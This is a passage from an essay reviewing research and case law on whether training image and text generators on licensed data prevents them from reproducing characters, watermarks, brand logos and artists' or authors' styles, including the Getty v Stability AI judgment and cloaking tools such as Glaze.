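The 70% figure overstates the risk to an ordinary user, because the researchers selected prompts that were likely to work. Some prompts also referred fairly directly to the protected work, such as one for a Zelda game that begins with the game's subtitle, "Breath of the wild". A "match" meant only that a similarity score passed 0.85, which is not a legal finding.

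Neither study tested a model trained on a licensed corpus, and I doubt that the shortest prompts would work as well on one. "Videogame, plumber" probably produces Mario because web images captioned with both words usually show Mario. In support of this kind of explanation, He and colleagues found that words chosen from LAION's image captions generally worked better than words chosen from text-only collections. In a corpus of personal photographs, most pictures of plumbers show people repairing sinks. Someone who asks a model trained on those photographs for a videogame plumber would be less likely to get Mario by accident, which is a benefit of excluding unlicensed images.

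A text encoder trained on the web could undo some of that benefit. He et al. wrote 100 descriptions of each character and ranked them by how close they were to the character's name in the model's text encoder. The closest descriptions produced 24 of the 50 characters, while the most distant produced 16. The encoder may carry associations from web captions into a generator that never trained on those captions.

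When users describe a character at length, they supply much of the design themselves. A model trained on licensed pictures may then produce the character simply because it is good at following descriptions.

### How much to remove

Anyone who wants to exclude a character has to decide which pictures count, and Bogen and colleagues use Spider-Man to show how hard this is. If a developer removes only the official images it can identify, photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man for Halloween remain. It could instead remove everything that might help a model draw him, including comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form. That might work, but it would ruin the model. Excluding Mickey Mouse this thoroughly would similarly mean removing other cartoon mice, even though they don't infringe anything.

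A reasonable middle course is to remove every picture in which people would recognise the character, including pictures of costumes and toys, but keep photographs of spiders. This would also remove some harmless photographs, such as a birthday party with a Spider-Man balloon, and some lawful parodies. Some pictures would be borderline, such as one of a home-made superhero costume in red and blue. But if depictions are the main reason that CommonCanvas can draw these characters by name, removing them should make the most obvious prompts much less effective.

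However, someone has to write the list of characters. A developer will think of Spider-Man and Mickey Mouse, but probably not the hero of a little-known web comic. Obscurity gives that character some protection, because few people photograph its merchandise. Moderately popular characters may be most at risk, because fans photograph them often enough for a model to learn them, but they are not famous enough to be on the developer's list.

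No matter which pictures the developer removes from the training data, a user could still generate the character by describing it in detail, as long as the model can draw masks, webs and tight red-and-blue costumes.

### Whether exclusion makes characters rarer

Excluding pictures of a character from the training data may be worthwhile even if it guarantees nothing. Bogen and colleagues accept that it could make similar outputs less likely. For a service that makes millions of pictures a day, producing such outputs at a rate of 1% instead of 50% would mean far fewer copies of rights holders' characters.

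Gokaslan and colleagues compared small versions of CommonCanvas with Stable Diffusion 2, which was trained on web images. Given the prompt "an image of elsa from frozen", Stable Diffusion 2 produced a recognisable Elsa and CommonCanvas did not. For "the lion king", Stable Diffusion 2 produced characters like those in the film, under a misshapen Disney logo, and CommonCanvas again did not.

Gokaslan and colleagues also tried prompts that only suggest a character. CommonCanvas produced a figure much like Elsa from "ice princess", an Indiana Jones who resembled Harrison Ford from a prompt for an archaeologist with a whip and a fedora, and a likeness of Harry Potter from a prompt for a teenage wizard with round glasses. The researchers judged that its pictures resembled the characters less than Stable Diffusion 2's did, and concluded that it is less likely to generate them. This is plausible,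 but the evidence is a set of side-by-side pictures, without counts.

The licences may not be the only reason for the difference. *Frozen* came out in late 2013, near the end of the period the Flickr collection covers, so the corpus would have few pictures of Elsa under any licensing rule. The small CommonCanvas models were also worse at drawing faces in general and specific celebrities, which by itself would lead them to produce fewer recognisable characters. Alkhatib and colleagues got their likenesses from the larger network, so a more capable model trained on the same licensed pictures may draw more characters.

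A fairer comparison would use two networks of the same design. The larger CommonCanvas models use the design of Stable Diffusion XL, which produced 33 of the 50 characters that He and colleagues asked for by name. Anyone could run the same 50 names through CommonCanvas-XL-C. I would expect it to produce clearly fewer, mostly characters that people were already wearing as costumes or buying as toys by 2014.

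## Trademarks, logos and watermarks

The Flickr photographs that show people dressed as Spider-Man also show shop signs, trainers and cans of drink with their makers' names on them. An image generator trains on the whole picture, so it learns what those brands look like too. A caption such as "my new Nikes" helps it connect the name with the swoosh. Some pictures also have a mark added afterwards, such as a stock agency's watermark or a photographer's studio logo. Language models also learn brand names from text, but a sentence that mentions a brand seldom misleads anyone about who is selling what.

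### Why models learn watermarks so easily

Getty Images' software stamps nearly the same grey, translucent banner with the company's name in the same place on every preview on its website, though the photographs underneath have little in common. In the earlier calculation about Snoopy, the design survived averaging while the details of each picture faded. A watermark survives even better because it varies less than Snoopy, who looks different on a mug and on a balloon.

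Suppose 30% of the training pictures captioned "news photo" have the same watermark banner. When a diffusion model starts generating, the picture is almost all noise, and the lowest-loss estimate of the final picture is the average of all the pictures that fit the caption. That average contains the banner at 30% strength. As the noise falls, the picture increasingly resembles either those with a banner or those without, and the model completes the banner or drops it. A model that had learned the data perfectly would put a banner on 30% of its pictures for that prompt.

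Getty sued Stability AI in England partly over such banners. The High Court of Justice's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) records that the expert witnesses agreed a model probably needs many different watermarked pictures to learn the watermark separately from the pictures. If it trained on one watermarked picture many times, they agreed, it would memorize the whole picture. They also thought it may be harder to find a prompt that produces a watermark than one that produces a memorized picture, because the watermark appeared with so many different captions.

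Some words made a watermark more likely. In Getty's tests, prompts containing "news photo" produced Getty's own banner, and prompts containing "vector art" produced that of iStock, its sister site for illustrations and stock pictures. *Hey That's Mine! Imperceptible Watermarks are Preserved in Diffusion Generated Outputs* (Ditria and Drummond, 2023) suggests why. Ditria and Drummond trained a diffusion model on pictures with watermarks too faint to see, and the pictures it generated contained them too. When a watermark appeared with a particular feature in the training data, it also appeared with that feature in the outputs.

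### Getty Images v. Stability AI

By the end of the trial in June 2025, Getty had dropped much of its case. It had no evidence that Stability trained the models in the UK, and Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the outputs Getty said infringed its copyright. The remaining claims concerned the watermarks and whether the model itself was an unlawful copy.

For the trademark claim, Getty had to show that each version of Stable Diffusion had given at least one user in the UK a picture with one of its marks. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith reached these conclusions:

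| Version | Marks that UK users had probably received | Marks infringed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.4 | Getty and iStock | iStock |
| 2.0 and 2.1 | Getty | Getty |
| XL and 1.6 | None | None |

Ordinary users had complained about Getty watermarks in pictures from the earlier versions. One asked version 2.1 for "photo of two girls hugging" and got a picture with a Getty mark. Another asked for a Japanese temple garden and reported something like Getty's stamp on half the results. Getty's side tried 2,600 times to get a watermark from XL and 1.6, using prompts designed to produce one, and none appeared. Other tests produced one marked picture from XL and three from 1.6, but those prompts were Getty's own captions or close variants, which the judge did not think ordinary users would type.

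The most likely reason for the improvement is that Stability got better at removing watermarked pictures from the training data. Version 1.1 apparently had no such filter. Version 1.2 continued that training without pictures judged more than 50% likely to have a watermark. It still produced watermarks, which is unsurprising because further training is slow to erase what a model has learned. Before releasing XL, Stability worked specifically on removing Getty's marks. When a development version produced one anyway, an employee blamed people who copy Getty pictures to Pinterest.

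This is some of the best real-world evidence that leaving something out of training data can nearly remove it from outputs. The versions also differed in other ways, so the comparison was not a controlled experiment. Watermarks are an unusually easy case because software can search for one fixed pattern. A model is also unlikely to assemble the words "Getty Images" on a grey banner from unrelated pictures.

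Nobody measured how often ordinary users got watermarks. Stability generated 4,000 pictures from 1,000 real users' prompts with each of four versions, and the judge did not accept the near-absence of watermarks as proof that the 2.x versions never produced them. She was right to be cautious, because even if one picture in 10,000 had a watermark, a sample of 4,000 would contain none 67% of the time. By Getty's account, Stability's web service, DreamStudio, had produced 170 million pictures by October 2022. At one in 10,000, about 17,000 of them would have had a watermark. Stability held 243 million pictures made by DreamStudio users, but Getty chose not to ask for them.

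The judge called her trademark findings "historic and extremely limited in scope". They rest on a few example pictures in which the mark was clear enough to read. A smudge or a badly garbled word might not infringe. She rejected a further claim that the watermarks had damaged the marks' reputation or exploited it unfairly, and said it was impossible to know how many infringing pictures users had received.

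The judge's reasoning about responsibility applies more broadly than these findings. Stability argued that the user controls what the model produces. She held that Stability itself used the marks, because it had trained the model, could have filtered out the watermarked pictures and offered the service that generated the outputs. Users do not choose the training data. If other courts agree, a developer cannot defend against a trademark claim simply by arguing that the user wrote the prompt.

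Getty lost on copyright. It argued that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" because making the model in the UK would have infringed its copyright. The judge held that a model that does not store or reproduce the works is not an infringing copy. Getty did not argue that the model stored any of its photographs, so the judgment is weak evidence against the studies that extracted memorized pictures from Stable Diffusion.

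In December 2025 the judge let Getty appeal on copyright. According to Tobitt (2025), she said the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software. She refused Stability permission to appeal on trademarks, Mondaq reports. Getty took its copyright claim to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. A win for Getty would give developers another reason to license the pictures they train on, but would not clarify how they should handle logos.

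### What a licence covers

Licensing solves most of the problem with agency watermarks, because Getty's customers receive clean files, while a program that scrapes the website collects watermarked previews. Creative Commons collections are less safe. Someone may have uploaded a watermarked preview to Flickr and wrongly given it a Creative Commons license, and many photographers stamp their own names on pictures they share freely.

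Unlike watermarks, logos inside the scene remain in the clean file. The current Creative Commons attribution licence, CC BY 4.0, contains the sentence "Patent and trademark rights are not licensed under this Public License." For years Flickr offered version 2.0, which lacks that sentence but grants rights only in the copyrighted work.

Stock agencies deal with this partly by sorting their pictures. They sell "creative" pictures for uses such as advertising, and generally restrict "editorial" pictures, which show real events and often real brands, to uses such as news. An editorial licence lets a newspaper print a photograph of a footballer in a sponsor's shirt, but does not let anyone sell shirts with the sponsor's logo. An agency that licensed the same photograph for AI training could not give the developer that right either.

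### A soft-drink can from a freely licensed photograph

Suppose a photographer releases a picture of a corner shop under CC BY. The shop has a drinks company's logo over the door and a fridge full of its cans in the window. The developer has permission to train on the photograph, and the corpus contains thousands like it. When a user asks for "a cold can of soft drink on a picnic table", the model adds the company's logo because most of the cans in its training data had it.

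*CIDER* (2025), a paper on brand bias in image generators, reports that leading models frequently add real brands in response to generic prompts like this. The usual guidance setting may make the problem worse. With an empty negative prompt and a guidance scale of g, the odds of a branded can rather than a plain one are roughly

(odds given the prompt)ᵍ / (odds without the prompt)ᵍ⁻¹

Suppose branded cans outnumber plain ones two to one in pictures that fit the prompt, but plain cans, including food tins and paint cans, outnumber branded ones two to one in the whole corpus. With g = 1, the odds of a brand appearing are two to one, so about 67% of the generated pictures show one. With g = 3, the odds are 2³ / 0.5² = 32 to one, or about 97%. Real generators follow this rule only approximately, but the example shows how a brand can be more common in the outputs than in the data.

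Whether anyone has infringed the trademark depends on how the picture is used. A child who puts it in a school project is not using the logo in trade. A small firm that prints it on its own lemonade bottles is using the logo on the same kind of goods as the trademark owner, and customers may well think the famous company made the lemonade. A regional brand's logo is riskier than a world-famous one, because the firm would probably notice and remove the famous logo but may mistake the regional one for a new design generated by the model.

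The drinks company would have a harder case against the developer than Getty had against Stability. Getty had registered its marks for goods and services such as digital images and imaging services, which are close to what Stability supplied. A drinks company's main registrations are for drinks, which the developer does not sell. The company could argue that the outputs harm or exploit its reputation, a claim that does not require similar goods. But it would need to show that consumers' economic behaviour had changed or was seriously likely to change. Getty's claim of this kind failed.

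### Why independent creation is no answer

Suppose the developer had removed every photograph of the logo from the training data and the model produced it anyway. The lack of copying would help against a copyright claim but not a trademark claim, because trademark infringement by confusion does not require copying. The judgment lists six requirements: someone must use a sign in the UK, in the course of trade and without the owner's consent; the sign must be similar to the trademark; the goods or services must be similar; and the public must be likely to confuse the two.

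This matters most for simple signs. A model trained on striped fabric and plain white trainers could easily produce Adidas's mark of three parallel stripes. A user who asks for "running shoes with three diagonal stripes" might get something close to the mark even if the training data included no Adidas shoes, and a shop that sold shoes with that design could not defend itself by producing the list of training pictures. The list might still help the shop against a claim of unfair advantage, since English courts are more likely to find an advantage unfair if the defendant meant to exploit the mark's reputation.

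### How often image models produce brands

*From Unlearning to UNBRANDING* (Malarz, Manjak and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest set of figures, based on 1,759 prompts aimed at 12 well-known brands. Some prompts named the brand, but most only hinted at it, for example by asking for a "German car". A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, then checked each output for the intended brand. It detected the brand in 49% of pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 62% from Stable Diffusion XL, 73% from FLUX.1-dev and 75% from Stable Diffusion 3.5.

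These percentages are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user gets a logo, because the researchers kept only prompts that had already produced the brand. The judging model also detected a brand in 21% of pictures that had none. The comparison between models is more useful and suggests that newer generators draw brands more reliably. A filter for watermarks does not remove the logos on shoes, and XL drew the 12 brands more often than version 1.4 did, even though it appears to have stopped producing Getty's banner in ordinary use.

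In *DOGS*, Zou, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how much closer a generated logo was to a particular company's real logo than to that of another company chosen at random. They tested 100 brands, and a score of zero meant no closer than chance. With FLUX.1-schnell, the average was 0.20 when the prompt named the brand, 0.08 when it described the company without naming it and 0.06 when it described only the design. Most of the resemblance therefore depended on the name. The score has no legal meaning, and a small average could include a few very close copies.

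Neither study tested a model trained on a licensed corpus, and nobody appears to have published a rate for one. The same 1,759 prompts would be a reasonable first test of CommonCanvas-XL-C if researchers added ordinary prompts not selected for producing brands.

### What developers do about brands

The simplest precaution is to choose pictures that contain few brands, for example by leaving out editorial photographs, as Getty did. A commercial stock library may be much safer than a Creative Commons collection in this respect, because advertisers have long paid for pictures without other companies' logos. Filtering an existing collection is less reliable. The filter in *Opt-In Art*, which was designed to detect art in general, reduced pictures with logos from 36 to 12 in every 10,000. At that rate, a filtered corpus of 10 million pictures would still include 12,000 with logos.

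Removing logos from training images also leaves the shapes of products. Malarz and colleagues erased the badges from 99 generated pictures of BMW cars, and the judging model still identified every car as a BMW, which it could do from features such as the grille. A developer who blurred every badge in the training data would therefore still train a model that draws recognisable BMWs. The law can protect a product's distinctive appearance, known as trade dress, such as the shape of the Coca-Cola bottle.

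Blocking brand names in prompts deals with the most obvious requests. Zou and colleagues went further and built prompts only from an approved vocabulary of design terms, with no brand names. With FLUX.1-schnell, this reduced the score for prompts that named a brand from 0.20 to 0.02. This approach suits a logo-making tool, but a general image generator could hardly restrict its users to a list of design terms. Blocking names also doesn't help with the soft-drink can, because the user never named a brand.

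Developers can also try to stop a finished model from producing brands, but Malarz and colleagues found that current methods either leave the brand in or ruin the picture. One method eliminated the brands from Stable Diffusion XL's outputs, but the new pictures scored zero for similarity to the originals. The best method overall cut the share of pictures with brands from 54% to 32%. Putting the brand in the negative prompt barely lowered the share, from 58.4% to 57.8%.

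As a last check, a developer can search each picture for logos before the user sees it. The judging model was right about 91% of the time on a test set in which half the pictures had brands, but its warnings would be much less reliable in a service where brands are rare. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 pictures show a real brand. Even if the software caught all 20, a false-alarm rate of 21% would make it flag about 206 of the other 980, so more than nine in ten warnings would be wrong. A developer could use such software to warn users, but few people would accept a service that blocked every picture it flagged.

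Some developers offer an indemnity, a promise to cover a customer's legal costs and damages if someone sues over an output. Trademark claims are hard to cover this way because the developer cannot know whether the customer will use a picture in a slide show or on a bottle. OpenAI's and Google's terms for business customers have excluded trademark claims that arise from a customer's use of an output in trade. Under such terms, the lemonade firm would have no protection in the one situation where it was likely to need it.

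## Imitating an artist's style

Software can search training pictures for Getty's banner because the banner always looks much the same. A style is harder to search for because it consists of habits that run through an artist's pictures, such as a palette or a way of painting light, and other artists share many of them. To test whether a model can imitate an artist whose work was not in its training data, researchers can train one on no art and then give it a few of that artist's paintings. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues came close to doing this.

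### A model trained on photographs

The team built the Blank Canvas dataset of 9.1 million photographs by using their caption and image filter to remove art from a research collection. In a hand-checked sample of 10,000, about 0.7% still contained art, down from 3.15% before filtering. Most of the remaining art was sculptures, logos and installations, and none was paintings. The team estimates that 32.9% of the pictures used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 contain art.

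A sample of this size can't rule out a small number of paintings in the full dataset. If three in every 10,000 pictures showed a painting, the sample would still contain none about 5% of the time, and the full dataset would contain roughly 2,700. If those were spread over many painters, a model would have very little of each painter's work to learn from.

The model has the same design as Stable Diffusion 1.4, but its autoencoder and denoising network were trained only on photographs, and its text encoder is BERT, which was trained only on text. BERT may have learned that Van Gogh painted sunflowers, but not what his brushstrokes look like, which an encoder trained on web pictures could have learned.

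Ren and colleagues also checked whether any prompt could produce Van Gogh's style. They used textual inversion, in which software searches for an artificial word that makes a model produce pictures like a given set. This worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but failed on the photograph-only model. It is a harder test than typing the painter's name because the software can try inputs that no user could type. The team shows this result only for Van Gogh.

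### What the adapter learns

The next step was to add styles with adapters. The team used a common kind called LoRA, which leaves each large table of weights W unchanged and adds a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million weights, but the smallest correction, with one column in B and one row in A, needs only 2,000. Ren and colleagues added these corrections only to the last part of the denoising network, which fills in detail. Earlier layers affect the overall layout more, which the researchers considered less a matter of style.

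They trained a separate adapter for each of 17 well-known artists, including Monet, Picasso and Warhol, on between 9 and 50 paintings that they had picked for a consistent look. Each painting had a plain caption C, such as "people walking along a riverside path", and a second caption C* that added "in the style of V* art", where V* is a made-up word. The style loss is the usual diffusion loss with the longer caption:

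style loss = ‖ε′(x, C*) − ε‖²

Here x is the painting with noise added, ε is that noise, and ε′ is the adapted network's estimate of it. On its own, this loss would let the adapter make every picture look like a Monet, whatever the prompt. The content loss discourages that by comparing the adapted network with the original one, ε₀, when the caption does not mention the style:

content loss = ‖ε′(x, C) − ε₀(x, C)‖²

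The program minimizes the style loss plus 50 times the content loss. This trains the adapter to connect the painter's style with the made-up word and otherwise leave the model's behavior unchanged. When the team used the adapters to restyle existing pictures, adding the content loss raised the average style score from 0.14 to 0.29.

### How close the imitations came

That score comes from the Contrastive Style Descriptor, a network that turns each picture into a list of numbers, so that pictures in similar styles get similar lists. According to *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026), the network characterizes style through colour, texture, shape and other visual features. The score is the average similarity between a generated picture's list and those of the artist's paintings, where identical lists would score 1. It is useful for comparing methods, but no particular value shows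 that an imitation has succeeded.

For new pictures in an artist's style, the photograph-only model with an adapter scored 0.34, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.22 when the prompt named the artist. Ren and colleagues also showed people three paintings by an artist and asked which of two other pictures matched the style better. After excluding careless workers, they had 2,242 answers from 42 people. Participants chose the adapted model's picture over Stable Diffusion's picture 76.2% of the time when the Stable Diffusion prompt simply named the artist. They chose it only 31.5% of the time when Stable Diffusion used StyleAligned, a method that takes the style from a reference picture, and 17.5% of the time when the alternative was a real painting.

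The comparison with the name prompt favours the adapter. The team measured similarity to the same paintings that the adapter had trained on, which they had picked to look alike. "Picasso" in a prompt covers seven decades of very different work, so Stable Diffusion could produce a good Picasso from the wrong period and score lower. Stable Diffusion 1.4 dates from 2022, and newer generators may be much harder to beat. The adapted model also followed the rest of the prompt less well. Still, regardless of the baseline, a model that had trained on almost no art learned a recognisable style from an average of about 22 paintings.

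One living painter, Alan Kenny, let the team train an adapter on 11 of his works. He thought the compositions of the generated pictures were weak, but said that if the pictures appeared online, people who knew his work would text him about them. "They would spot it, and I spot it," he said. He found this "terrifying and a bit exciting at the same time".

Kenny had agreed to the experiment, and it shows how a developer could imitate artists' styles with their consent. The developer would train a base model on photographs, without needing millions of paintings from people who never agreed. It would then sell adapters for artists who want to take part, and share the income with them. If an artist later withdrew, the developer could delete that artist's adapter without retraining the base model.

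But the same arrangement does little to protect an artist who refuses. Anyone who can download the base model and a couple of dozen of the artist's pictures can train the adapter without asking. *Opt-In Art* acknowledges that restricting the training data may therefore not be enough to protect a style. For artists worried about imitation, this matters more than the business opportunity, because the people most likely to imitate them don't ask for permission.

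### Names, reference pictures and adapters

A user can imitate an artist's style by naming the artist, supplying a reference picture or training an adapter. A licensed corpus affects each method differently.

Naming an artist in a prompt works only if the model has learned to connect the name with the style. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish artist whose name worked as a prompt because the training data included many of his pictures labelled with his name. The paper notes that such prompts often fail for artists with less work online.

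In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many training pictures a model needs to imitate an art style or a famous face. For three versions of Stable Diffusion, they counted the training pictures of hundreds of styles and faces, generated 1,000 pictures of each, and looked for the count at which the resemblance rose sharply. That count was between 200 and 600, depending on the model and the subject. The estimate comes from comparing different artists and people within the same model. Training new models on different numbers of one artist's pictures would be more reliable, but the researchers put the cost at about $10 million per artist.

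If the estimate is even roughly right, a model will not learn to connect a living painter's name with a style from a few photographs of a gallery wall. A licensed corpus should therefore make an artist's name useless in a prompt for most living artists. Names will still work for Van Gogh, whose paintings are in the public domain, and for an illustrator who has released hundreds of drawings under an open licence. Users can also describe a style instead of naming the artist, and the model may produce something close by combining features it learned separately.

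Reference pictures need no training at all. StyleID, for example, works in the generator's attention layers, where each part of a picture sends out a "query" and collects information from other parts through their "keys" and "values". According to *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, the method keeps the queries of the picture it is changing, which preserves the content, and takes the keys and values from the reference. Ren and colleagues compared StyleID, StyleAligned and their own adapter on five artists, with these average style scores:

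| Method | Photograph-only model | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on about 15 paintings | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| StyleAligned, one reference picture | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| StyleID, one reference picture | 0.11 | 0.29 |

Both reference methods did badly on the model trained without art. They seem to need a base model that has already learned about painting in general. The adapter supplies that knowledge itself, though it may have scored higher on the photograph-only model only because the team had tuned it for that model.

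People might still be able to use reference pictures with a model trained on a licensed corpus. The Blank Canvas dataset leaves out nearly all art, while a licensed corpus can include every public-domain painting that a museum has photographed, as well as Creative Commons illustrations. A model could probably learn enough about painting from Monet and Hokusai to imitate the style of a reference picture by a living artist. Running StyleAligned on CommonCanvas, whose training pictures include art, would be a simple way to check.

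Adapters work with either kind of base model. In 2023, Shan and colleagues reported that a user could fine-tune a model on as few as 20 works in under 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. A Reddit user had already fine-tuned a model on the work of the American illustrator Hollie Mengert and shared it online. In November 2026, Kang, Park and colleagues treated it as established in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* that a single artwork is enough.

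A developer can prevent this by keeping the model's weights private and refusing to train adapters on users' pictures. These measures restrict access to the model, and they work equally well for one trained on the open web. They also cover only that developer's model, and a determined imitator can download another.

Using a licensed corpus changes who has copied the artist's work. If a company trains its base model on licensed data and someone else, such as an anonymous Reddit user, trains an adapter for it on downloaded paintings, only that person has copied the work. The artist may therefore have a claim against the Reddit user, but a much weaker one against the company.

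### Imitating an author's prose

Novelists face a similar problem. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading US creative-writing programmes, to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 celebrated authors. Three chatbots did the same task with the same instructions, which included 20 excerpts by the author and a description of the style. The team then bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and fine-tuned a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on each author's books.

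The same 28 writers and 516 other people with college degrees compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. They judged which passage was better written. They also judged which was closer to the author's style, with the author's original passage in front of them. The writers never judged their own work. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage.

| Readers | Question | Prompted chatbots | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
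|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Writers | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Better written | 57% | 70% |

When writers judged style, they chose the prompted chatbots' passages about 29% of the time. The study reports its results for prompted chatbots as odds ratios, in this case 0.16. The odds ratio is (p / (1 − p))², where p is the probability that readers choose the AI passage.

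Trained readers were not satisfied with prose from a model prompted with an author's name and 20 reference passages, but they were satisfied with prose from a model fine-tuned on the author's work. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, while the writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The results were no better for authors with more text to train on. A leading AI detector recognised 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

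The fine-tuned models did more than recite their training data. Chakrabarty and colleagues left the original passages out of the fine-tuning data, found no verbatim copying from that data in the outputs, and measured little overlap in wording with the originals. One limit of the experiment is that each fine-tuned model supplied a single passage, so the right-hand column is based on 30 AI passages. The models also trained on complete works, while the human writers worked from 20 excerpts. The experiment did not test whether the models could write a good novel.

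*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the same reversal. Experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of comparisons with prompted chatbots, but preferred the AI passage in 62% of comparisons after fine-tuning. It is a companion study with the same writers and authors, so it adds little independent confirmation. In interviews with 21 of the writers, many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing.

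GPT-4o had probably trained on many of these authors' books, so the experiment does not show how well a base model trained only on licensed text would do. A closer equivalent of the photograph-only model would be Comma, which Kandpal's team trained on openly licensed and public-domain text. If someone fine-tuned Comma on a living novelist's books, readers could judge whether it imitated the novelist as well as GPT-4o did. Comma has already learned English prose from thousands of older novels, so it might need to learn little more than the novelist's particular habits.

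A licensed base model would reduce one danger of such fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on one novelist's books began to reproduce books by other authors, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little of this effect. They infer that the novels reactivated text the models had memorized during their initial training. A base model that has never trained on a modern novel has no memorized copy of it to reactivate. A licensed base would not prevent the imitation of style, which comes from the fine-tuning itself.

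### Why copyright seldom covers a style

Copyright protects expression but mostly does not protect style, partly because courts test for infringement by comparing one work with another. An artist's style is spread over many works and built from techniques that others also use. If the first painter to combine flat shapes with smooth gradients owned that combination, every later painter who wanted to use it would need permission. Human artists also learn by imitation, and the law has long accepted the resulting competition.

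The line between style and expression is not perfectly clear, though. Chakrabarty and Dhillon quote the legal scholar Sobel, who describes style as "a constellation of expressive choices" that may be protectable in combination even when no single choice is. Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, read EU law as allowing stylistic choices and narrative structure to count towards infringement. They fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 on translations of historical Dutch literature and found that the output moved closer to the books in writing style, narrative voice, characters and plot. An AI judge scored the similarity, and the researchers say that legal experts still need to check how the scores relate to infringement. Writers also share many habits, and the models' output resembled the books to some extent even before fine-tuning.

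In the US, authors have a better argument against the copying that precedes the imitation. Chakrabarty and colleagues contend that fine-tuning a model on one author's collected works to imitate them should not be fair use, because the results compete with that author's books. The judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* expected famous authors with loyal readers to suffer little from AI substitutes, but readers in their study liked imitations of famous authors very much. This finding is a fair challenge to the judge's guess, but the study measured blind preferences between short passages, not sales. Readers who know that a book is AI-written may still prefer to buy the real author's.

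This argument would apply to someone who fine-tuned a model to imitate an author, but not to the model's developer if the developer's licensed corpus contained none of the author's books. Artists depend mostly on what developers choose to block for protection against imitations by the base model itself. In 2025, after pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli became popular among ChatGPT users, OpenAI announced that it would refuse some requests for the styles of living artists, according to the University of Cambridge.

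### Cloaking pictures against adapters

Artists can also try to make their pictures useless for training adapters. The best-known tool for this is Glaze, which Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago released in 2023. It changes a picture's pixels so slightly that people notice little or nothing, but a model's feature extractor, the part that turns pixels into numbers, produces numbers typical of a different style. The numbers for a realistic charcoal portrait might resemble those for an abstract painting. An adapter trained on many pictures altered this way should then learn the wrong style.

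In the original tests, Glaze succeeded more than 92% of the time under normal conditions and more than 85% of the time against attempts to defeat it, as judged both by surveyed artists and by an automatic measure. When an artist could cloak only a quarter of their online work, 87.2% of the artists surveyed still rated the protection as successful. By June 2025, Glaze and its sister tool Nightshade had almost nine million downloads combined.

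Later studies were much less encouraging. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) found in a user study that people could easily get around Glaze and two similar tools with ordinary image software. The Glaze team responded with a more resistant version. Another group then presented LightShed, a program that detects and removes such cloaks, and wrote in TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) that these tools offer "only a false sense of protection". LightShed's widely quoted detection rate of 99.98% is for Nightshade, not Glaze. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) later found that general-purpose image models can also remove many kinds of cloak.

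The Glaze team calls the tool "not a permanent solution" and says it does little for styles that a base model has already learned. Licensed corpora and cloaks therefore complement each other, since a licensed corpus keeps most living artists' styles out of the base model and Glaze tries to keep people from adding them later. However, Glaze computes its changes using a publicly available feature extractor, and most imitators have used Stable Diffusion. A cloak designed for that model may work less well on a licensed one whose autoencoder was trained on different pictures.

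In reply to Hönig and colleagues, Glaze's developers compare their tool to spam filters and antivirus software, which are useful even though attackers sometimes beat them. They add that removing a cloak can destroy detail, especially in heavily textured art. Partial protection can discourage a casual imitator. But Glaze differs from a spam filter, which can be improved before the next message arrives, because an artist cannot update a picture that someone has already downloaded. Hönig and colleagues point out that the artist has to act first, and the imitator can wait for a better removal method.

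The protection also varies widely from picture to picture. Kang and colleagues tested six other cloaking methods on 300 artworks and counted a work as protected if about half of the imitations lost the style or came out too distorted to use. When they used one method and strength for every picture and limited how visible the changes could be, 17.8% of the works fell short by one measure of style, as did 48.4% of the quarter that were hardest to protect. Choosing the method and strength separately for each picture cut these figures to 3.8% and 3.0%. But if the imitator first cleaned the pictures with a strong removal method, no setting protected many of them. The software Kang and colleagues built may be most useful for warning artists, before they post a picture, that a cloak is unlikely to protect it.

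## What keeping a work out of training can guarantee

Even a developer who trains only on licensed data cannot guarantee that the model's outputs will never infringe copyright, because a user can paste in a protected poem and ask the model to repeat it. Computer scientists have therefore looked for narrower guarantees that a developer could prove. They compare the real model with a hypothetical one trained without the protected work, and the same comparison can be used to work out what a licensed corpus guarantees.

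### Near access-freeness

The first such attempt came from Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. For each protected work C, they assume a "safe" model s that trained without access to C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every protected work, every prompt x and every possible output y,

p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × s(y | x)

Adding this up over all the outputs that are substantially similar to C gives

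chance that p copies C ≤ 2ᵏ × chance that s copies C

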